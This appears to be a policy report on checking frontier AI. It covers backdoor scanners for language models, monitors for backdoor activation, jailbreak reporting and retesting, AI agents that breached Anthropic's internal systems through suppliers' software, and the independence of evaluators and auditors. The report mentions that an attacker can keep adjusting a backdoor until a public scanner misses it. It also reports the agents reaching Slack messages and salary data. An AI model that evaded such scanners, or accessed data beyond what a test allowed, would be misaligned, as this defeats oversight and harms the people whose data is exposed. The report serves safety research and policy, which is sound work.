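Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct backdoor triggers from the model itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six models.

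Missing 5 of 41 backdoors is good for a difficult problem, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, calculated by the method used for AIUC-1's clean tests. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion weights, less than half as many as the largest Granite 4.2 model.

Some other results rest on even less evidence. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, but on only one backdoored model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts resembling the trigger. For a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", the method's top suggestions included phrases about being deployed. None of these set off the backdoor, but they would give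 an investigator a good idea of where to look.

A company can also monitor a model for signs that a backdoor is taking effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to distinguish imminent misbehaviour from normal operation. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gives 50%, and some worked without any knowledge of the trigger. The models were built for the experiments, so a real attacker's backdoor might be harder to detect.

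These successes are consistent with the theorem, because the scanners caught the kinds of backdoor that researchers usually plant, while Goldwasser and colleagues describe one designed to be undetectable. An attacker can also run a public scanner before releasing a model and keep adjusting the backdoor until the scanner misses it. A clean scan therefore does more to rule out a backdoor from a careless attacker than one from a skilled attacker, and a company with a lot to lose should also consider who trained the model.

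### From worthless reports to real flaws

AI systems are now finding many flaws in ordinary software, including the open-source components that AI products are built on. Some of the best figures come from curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes details of the reports the project receives.

For a time, many of these reports were worthless. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one in which the faulty function didn't exist and the crash never happened. According to LWN, he asked submitters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He also tried banning them, but they could open new accounts. Shaming them in public helped a little. In January 2026 curl ended its paid bounty.

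Report quality then improved quickly. By spring, curl was confirming about 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which describes the same trend in the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and Django. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that worthless reports were "practically gone". All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI.

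Better models are the obvious explanation, but ending the bounty probably helped too, since people no longer had a reason to send in guesses in the hope of being paid. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, had a similar experience. Most of the reports it received through all channels involved AI, but Apache's *huntr.com discontinued* describes those from Huntr, which still paid bounties, as especially "sloppy". It says "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", and Apache stopped accepting Huntr's reports.

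The best AI-assisted work has been very productive. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that the security company Aisle used AI tools and a team of engineers to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other group or individual. Anthropic found a high-severity flaw, only the third of that severity that curl had published since 2021.

After that discovery, curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November it sent curl 45 findings at once, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

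| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but it far too often labeled these problems vulnerabilities. The change recommended in the completely wrong finding would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Stenberg adds that curl has recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so some of the ordinary bugs might have qualified earlier.

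### Who pays for the sorting

Anthropic pays to run the scanner, but curl's maintainers have to work out which findings matter. Stenberg says this takes hours to days per report. Assuming a guess of four hours each, the 45 findings would take 180 hours, or 36 hours per confirmed vulnerability. An accurate report can take longer to handle than a worthless one, because the maintainers have to understand it and often fix something.

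AI doesn't yet seem ready to take over rating the severity of reported flaws. Feng and colleagues asked eight language models to rate their 240 Huntr reports. The best result without extra training was 49.6% correct, only about ten percentage points better than answering "medium" every time. The models overrated severity far more often than they underrated it, and when given a worked example, none recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. Most of these models are now old, but a newer one, tried on a few reports, also took one report to describe a more serious attack than the person who submitted it had claimed.

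In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers took July off from vulnerability reports. Paid support continued during the break, and Stenberg had thought worried companies might sign up for it, but Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, says no new customers did. By late October, curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

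curl now handles reports of low and medium severity in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit each flaw, at the expense of curl's users. He sees no way to avoid it, since the maintainers can't keep up on their own.

Huntr ended its bounties for open-source software, taking no new reports after 30 June 2026, and now runs contests in which people attack AI agents that it hosts. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* says one aim was to relieve maintainers of "the heavy, slow burden of manual triage". A computer can check whether an attack on a hosted agent has worked, so nobody has to read a long report. But the contests don't cover the software that the bounties did. Huntr said it would not process any reports still waiting on 31 July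 and would keep them private. Software in use may still contain some of the flaws they describe, without any public warning.

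## What happens after a flaw is reported

Software companies have a fairly settled routine for handling flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company confirms and fixes it, and one of them eventually publishes the details. AI developers now apply much of this routine to their models, where it doesn't work as well.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* sets out the usual steps for flaws in the company's own websites and computer systems. A researcher describes one flaw, its severity and how to reproduce it. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, then check whether the flaw exists and fix or reduce it "to the extent feasible". The researcher must keep the flaw secret until Anthropic gives written notice.

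The policy sets no fixed deadline for the repair. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it does set deadlines. From January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days to fix any other before Anthropic publishes it, down from 90 days for both, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. These rules generally don't apply to reports that Anthropic receives.

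Anthropic shortened the deadlines because a second AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody else has a 1% chance of finding a flaw each day. The chance that they find it is about 60% over 90 days, but 26% over 30 days.

A deadline doesn't guarantee that a flaw will be fixed. Anthropic says it still hasn't made public some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago, and it has now given the maintainers another 30 days. The security firm Alt Security has a similar backlog from the dozens of flaws it found in software built on the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. According to Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, fixes existed for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported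 privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the fixes, or Alt Security may have chosen those five because fixes were coming.

All of these are flaws in code, which an engineer can usually find and correct. Anthropic's disclosure policy excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's answers, and asks researchers to email those separately.

### Reproducing a bad answer

A company's staff normally have to reproduce a flaw before they can fix it. Drawing on their experience at Google, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that even a clear report and a video may not be enough to reproduce a flaw in a model. Closely related models can answer the same question differently, and further training can make a flaw disappear and later return. When an attempt fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report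 was wrong, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred attempts.

If a flaw appears in one in a hundred attempts on average, someone who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it. A tester would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A program can easily run that many, but somebody may still have to read the answers and decide whether any are harmful.

The staff also have to sort reports by severity. Many companies use the same scoring system, CVSS, for ordinary software, but there is no equivalent for jailbreaks that everyone accepts. Anthropic and its partners have drafted one scale for cyber jailbreaks and the bounty programme 0DIN uses its own, so the same jailbreak could get two quite different ratings. Brown and Jaycox point out that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it. Its severity therefore depends on what that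 person later does with the answer, which the company can only guess.

Duplicate reports also cause problems. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and its staff found it hard to decide when two jailbreaks were the same. This was one reason it left jailbreaks out of the programme.

### Warning other developers

A jailbreak often works on several developers' models, whereas a flaw in a company's website is usually for that company alone to fix. Anthropic asks researchers who find a shared flaw to report it separately to each affected organisation. A researcher whose jailbreak works on ten models might have to write ten reports and follow ten sets of rules, and would still miss any developer whose model nobody had tested.

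Anthropic's bounty rules for code flaws help a little by letting researchers report similar flaws to other companies and letting Anthropic share a report's details with third parties when a fix requires it. But those involved also have to agree on a publication date. If the first developer to finish its repair publishes immediately, it exposes users of the other nine models.

### Repairs that only lower the rate

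Once a company corrects a faulty line of code and users install the update, that flaw is normally gone. Brown and Jaycox warn that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and removing them all may be completely infeasible.

If a jailbreak works in 20% of attempts and the developer retrains the model until it works in 2%, an attacker needs about 50 attempts on average instead of about five. The developer can fairly say that it has mitigated the flaw, even though the researcher who reported it can still get the jailbreak to work.

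A short retest could mislead both of them. If the jailbreak still works 2% of the time after the repair, there is a 36% chance that it fails in all 50 of the developer's attempts. The developer would need about 150 attempts without a success to put the upper limit on the success rate at 2%, by the method used earlier for AIUC-1. These attempts would test only the original prompt, so the retest should also include new variations of it, as well as harmless questions to check that the repaired model doesn't refuse too many.

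Partial repairs also complicate publication. For software, Anthropic will wait 30 days after a fix is available before it shares full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. Waiting doesn't help as much with a jailbreak that still works 2% of the time, because attackers can use the details whenever they appear. The developer could instead publish the type of flaw, the success rates before and after the repair, and the number of attempts, but keep the prompt secret. Even a perfect repair to an open-weight model doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded.

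### Proposals for a shared system

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that researchers should use standard flaw reports, developers should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a body should coordinate reports that affect several developers.

A standard report would be most useful when a developer tries to reproduce the flaw. If every researcher recorded the exact model version, the settings, the full conversation and the number of successes and attempts, Google's staff would know whether to try a prompt 20 times or 300. A broad programme would give researchers somewhere to send a flaw that fits neither a security bounty nor a contest for universal jailbreaks. The coordinating body could warn all ten developers in the earlier example and set one publication date.

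Anthropic and OpenAI now both run programmes that reward reports of some flaws in model behaviour, though each has narrow rules about what qualifies. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reports that the US agency CISA and the organisation CERT, which both coordinate the handling of software flaws, have begun to include AI flaws in their work. Efforts to catalogue AI flaws remain fragmented, however. The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms, while the AI Vulnerability Database accepts cases from users. A jailbreak found before it hurt anyone would fit better in the second, so a buyer who searched only the first could easily miss it.

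### What researchers risk

Researchers who report a flaw may also be admitting that they broke a company's rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that terms of service often prohibit safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or legal action. A ban can end a project, because someone who tests a closed model can't continue without an account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening such bans.

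The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to computers a crime. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy covers only criminal charges, so companies can still sue. Copyright law can also restrict bypassing technical protections, although *FLARE-AI* notes that the US Copyright Office allows some exemptions for research.

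A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and within stated rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked AI companies for one in an open letter in March 2024. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published standard wording that companies can adopt. A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* makes three promises:

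- It exempts good-faith research from any terms of service that would get in the way.
- It won't sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the AI system being tested.
- If somebody else sues, it will make known, on request, that the research was done in good faith.

The wording is an advance because it covers AI safety research as well as traditional security work. But HackerOne's customers can choose whether to adopt it (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so researchers have to check each company's programme. The promise also covers only systems the company owns or controls. If a chatbot runs on another developer's model, a researcher who attacks it may need permission from both companies.

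In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Because the policy excludes adversarial testing of models, the promise may not cover someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak. HackerOne recommends protecting all good-faith research by default, because tying protection to particular terms can leave researchers unsure whether they have it.

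### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 Anthropic accused Cathedral, a company that had reported a serious weakness, of breaking its rules. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral ran its AI agents under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme.

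Both sides agree that the agents got in through other companies' business software. Cathedral says this took less than 12 hours and that its agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. It also says that the agents accessed as little data as possible, and that the findings should be a warning to American companies.

Anthropic confirms that Cathedral got into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It says Cathedral first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). This could be consistent with the 12 hours if Cathedral counted only the route that worked. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the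 activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the bounty rules and not disclosing everything it did. The article also reports that Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

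News coverage of the dispute doesn't identify the rule that Anthropic thinks Cathedral broke, but the published policy suggests two candidates. The policy excludes third-party systems, which is where Cathedral got in. Researchers must also avoid reading communications and go no further than needed to prove a flaw exists. Opening one Slack message might be enough to prove access, so opening hundreds would be hard to justify. A complete log of the agents' actions would settle much of this.

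Each company also had something to gain from its own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But under its own policy, Anthropic decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, so it would be judging a dispute in which it had a stake. Even a ruling in Cathedral's favour wouldn't bind the suppliers whose software the agents exploited.

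Because of the policy's limits, researchers may lose their legal protection if they enter a developer's systems through a supplier, so routes that criminals can use may go untested. A developer could partly solve this by getting its main suppliers to agree to such tests in advance.

### How often developers act

According to its own records, Google received more than 140 reports and paid out over $50,000 in the first year of its bounty for generative AI products. Brown and Jaycox say that about one report in six, or roughly 23 or more, led a product team to add a mitigation. The rate was similar across Google's bounties in general.

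That figure is from 2024. The other reports could have been mistaken, duplicated or out of scope, so it doesn't mean that Google ignored five out of six real flaws. Judging how well a developer responds requires knowing what share of confirmed flaws it repaired and how long the repairs took.

In November 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published a much larger count based on public documents. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The researchers first listed every distinct finding about a frontier model. From these they selected the adverse findings that were based on tests, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. They then applied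 criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings they could track | 211 |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a qualifying company response | 154 (86%) |
| Of the 211, findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 (19%) |
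| Of those 40, cases that involved binding action | 1 |

A company response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The mitigation had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. Suppose an institute reports a jailbreak, and the developer retrains its model and announces "improved safeguards" a month later without mentioning the institute. Even if the flaw is gone, the finding would still be among the 154.

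The 86% therefore measures missing public evidence, and the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings without such evidence, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. Companies have some innocent reasons to keep quiet. Describing a repair in detail can help attackers, and a developer that gets a finding before release may fix the flaw before anyone outside hears of it. Companies had also had only about three months to respond to the newest findings when the study came out.

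On the other hand, some of the 25 findings with a qualifying response may not have been successfully repaired. A company can announce a proportionate mitigation that turns out not to work, and outsiders may not have checked it, as with OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring.

Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on published evaluations. A bank that reads about a flaw in a model usually can't find out from public documents whether the developer has fixed it, so it has to ask the developer or repeat the test itself. With little effort, companies could make the next count much more informative by naming the report that prompted each repair, without revealing how the repair works.

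### What other industries require

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI developers might respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms, modelled on those in these industries, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up.

A government institute could have a right to test a developer's model. If it found a jailbreak, the developer would have to reply by a fixed date and either repair the flaw or explain why it wouldn't. The institute would then repeat the test, and check again when the next version came out. At present, each of these steps depends largely on what the developer has agreed to.

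Rules designed for other industries would need some changes. An inspector can confirm that a factory has replaced a broken part, but an institute that retests a model may find that a reported jailbreak now works in 2% of attempts instead of 20%. Somebody would have to decide beforehand what rate is low enough. A fixed deadline could also encourage developers to block the reported prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

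## Who pays the auditor, who qualifies and who must be audited

IBM hired Schellman, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators now working inside each company. A company that chooses who checks it can choose someone lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a field experiment on factories in India.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Normally a plant picked a private auditor, paid the fee and could hire a different one the following year. The auditor sent its readings to the state regulator, which could close plants that exceeded the limits.

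*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and put them under different rules. Each plant in this group was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a common pool, so the plant had no say over the auditor's pay. Independent staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

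Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

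The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

The effect on auditors is what one would expect from a simple model. Let B be what an auditor gains from a falsely favourable report, mainly future business. Let q be the chance that somebody exposes the report, and C the cost to the auditor if that happens. A purely self-interested auditor lies when

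B > q × C

Suppose a favourable report is worth $3 million in future fees to the auditor and exposure would cost it $10 million (both invented figures). The auditor gains by lying unless the chance of exposure is above 30%. If the client can't choose next year's auditor, the value of a favourable report might fall to $100,000, and a 1% chance of exposure would be enough to remove the temptation. The new rules in Gujarat lowered that value and raised the chance of exposure at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed or whether one would have worked alone.

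Auditors often cite their reputation as a reason to trust them. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI laws, points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had approved Enron's books. Andersen's collapse shows how much an auditor can lose from a bad audit, but that risk did not stop Andersen from approving the books.

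### Which parts would work for AI

A common pool would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy, and a public body could use the money to hire evaluators. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to help pay for administering its new AI law, so it has a way to collect the money.

Random assignment would be harder for AI models than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and few organisations can examine them. If three evaluators were qualified and one had helped a developer to design its monitoring, only two could be assigned to audit that developer. A regulator could instead appoint an evaluator for several years and forbid the developer to dismiss it, which would protect the evaluator's income and let it keep using what it had learned about the company.

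Repeat checks would work for some findings. A second team could reread a sample of the transcripts that the first team classed as harmless, or recalculate how much of a company's internal traffic its monitoring covers. A judgement that catastrophic risk is low would be much harder to recheck, since two honest teams could disagree. Repeat checks also wouldn't do much about a scope that was too narrow. An evaluator who wants to please a developer can leave out an awkward question, which is safer than inventing results.

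The drop in pollution is the result least certain to carry over to AI. Plants in Gujarat faced legal limits on pollution and possible closure, whereas most AI developers face no legal limit on what their models may do. An honest audit report might therefore embarrass a developer without forcing it to change anything.

### How AI evaluators get their money

METR says it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The British government pays for the UK AI Security Institute. Schellman and the other audit firms charge their clients, as financial auditors do. Accenture has a larger commercial interest because it has invested in embedded evaluation.

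An evaluator that declines payment from a developer still depends on it for access, and without access it has very little to publish. METR has no fees from Anthropic to lose, but it could lose its place inside the company. Responding to a similar worry in the comments on the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, said Redwood mostly avoids the problem because it doesn't rely much on official relationships with developers. Being "blackballed" would be a pity, the commenter said, but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence. This is partly because much of Redwood's work doesn't need a developer's cooperation. Organisations that specialise in testing unreleased models are in a weaker position because they do need it.

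Public money could help with both problems if it came with a legal right of access. The European think tank interface has urged the EU and its member states to build up a market of outside assessors through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own testing bodies. But a government that wants its AI industry to lead the world may not welcome evidence that its leading company is careless.

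The main proposals deal with different weaknesses, so it would make sense to combine several of them.

| Proposal | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fee no longer depends on pleasing the developer | The developer may still choose the evaluator and limit its access |
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer can't shop around for a lenient evaluator | Few evaluators are qualified, and the regulator has to know which ones |
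| Accreditation | Somebody checks competence and impartiality | The developer still pays |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Readers know when to be sceptical | The conflict itself |
| Repeat checks | Careless or invented results are more likely to come out | Questions that nobody asked |

Disclosing who pays the auditor is the cheapest proposal and probably the weakest. In Gujarat it was no secret who paid the auditors, and the readings were still false.

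### Who is competent to do it

Nobody has settled what an AI auditor needs to know. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc, and examined the case for making it a profession. The standard for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors requires only one year of AI-related work.

The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one "can't be audited". This seems too strict, since a good investigator can find a missing approval without being able to train a model. But he is right about technical claims, because an auditor who has never worked on reinforcement learning may not notice that a developer graded its model's written reasoning, or know why that matters.

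Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, writes in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence. Neither background qualifies somebody to assess everything. Desai also wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' own work. Stricter rules would favour established firms such as Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, but the proposals are still sensible.

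AI companies want to hire the people who have these skills. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement its frontier AI law, shows how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI. Such moves are legal and often useful because they spread knowledge in both directions, but they also mean that an evaluator may be examining a future employer. A waiting period before auditors can join a company they audited would reduce this conflict of interest, but it would also make auditing less attractive in a field that already has too few people.

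### Which rules require an outside check

Most of the new rules require developers to publish information. Only a few also require somebody else to check it.

| Rule | Whom it affects | Outside check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit | Signed in July 2026; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No audit required | Enacted |
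| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors and a state agency | Standards for auditors, and a register | Enacted in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission | Study of licences for auditors | Enacted in 2026; a licensing bill may follow in 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
| White House accord | Six companies | Outside auditor or evaluator | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

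Illinois has gone furthest. Its House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

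The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires an audit of any developer that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley, the auditor evaluates each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, examines its internal controls, identifies material deviations and recommends improvements where appropriate. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to send the audit report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

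The Granite models would probably fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of text fragments used in training. By that estimate, a model with 30 billion weights would reach the threshold only after about 556 trillion fragments, many times what developers normally report. IBM has more than enough revenue to count as large, but a bank that uses Granite shouldn't expect to learn anything from an Illinois audit. The threshold will also become less useful as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computing power, because it measures the computing used in training and not what the model can do.

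The Act requires auditors to have appropriate expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards, although no such standards exist yet for frontier AI. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), an auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant bribery, but the developer still chooses and pays an auditor that hopes to be rehired the next year, which is the same arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat.

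The penalties are modest too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, those are 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. If an audit cost $2 million (an invented figure), the company could spend less by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, leaving aside damage to its reputation.

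Three measures in California and Virginia address who qualifies as an AI auditor, but none requires developers to get an audit. According to Transparency Coalition, which testified on the California measures, SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 tells a state commission to study how to license independent verification organisations and to recommend a law. If California's standards are good, auditors in Illinois could use them in 2028.

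Congress may change all this. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, but it is still far from becoming law.

### The European code and its exceptions

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission can enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

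Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have independent outsiders evaluate them. To qualify, the outsiders need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate security for confidential information. Signatories give the EU's AI Office any reports the outsiders produce. For the public, signatories have to publish only summaries of their own safety documents, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

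The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. In the second case, the developer has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

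The first exception saves scarce experts from repeating every test on a slightly altered model, but it relies on the developer's own view that the new model is safe enough, which is roughly what an outsider would check. The second is practical because there may be no evaluators to hire, though it also gives developers an excuse for as long as the shortage lasts. A public list of when and why companies used each exception would make abuse easier to spot.

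### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

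The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. First, the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into other people's systems. Second, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works. Third, the company partners with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

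Reporting to the board is a strength, because managers under examination can easily ignore an auditor who reports only to them. The words "as intended" are a weakness, because a company can set very low goals for its controls and still meet them. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the same gap. As Desai pointed out in November, the accord also doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its controls.

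The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Each also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The companies set no date for finishing an audit.

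Oddly, these deadlines let the companies hire their auditor a month before their minimum standards have to exist, even though an auditor needs fixed criteria to audit against. Hiring early could be useful if the auditor challenges weak standards while there is still time to change them. But the auditor could also end up helping to write the standards and then judging its own work.

According to the December White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire the auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the September text, the company was to do the monitoring and the outsider was to check whether it worked. If an outside firm does the monitoring, someone else will have to audit that firm, though the December wording may just be loose drafting. Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps meet the deadline with their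 existing evaluators, since the accord allows an evaluator as well as an auditor.

### Should audits be compulsory?

A voluntary system misses the companies that most need checking, because careless developers can decline. A legal duty to be audited covers them too, at least within the law's territory, so careful developers no longer lose out to rivals that skip audits. It can also protect people who aren't customers and so can't demand evidence through a contract. Cooley notes that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and that Vietnam requires independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment.

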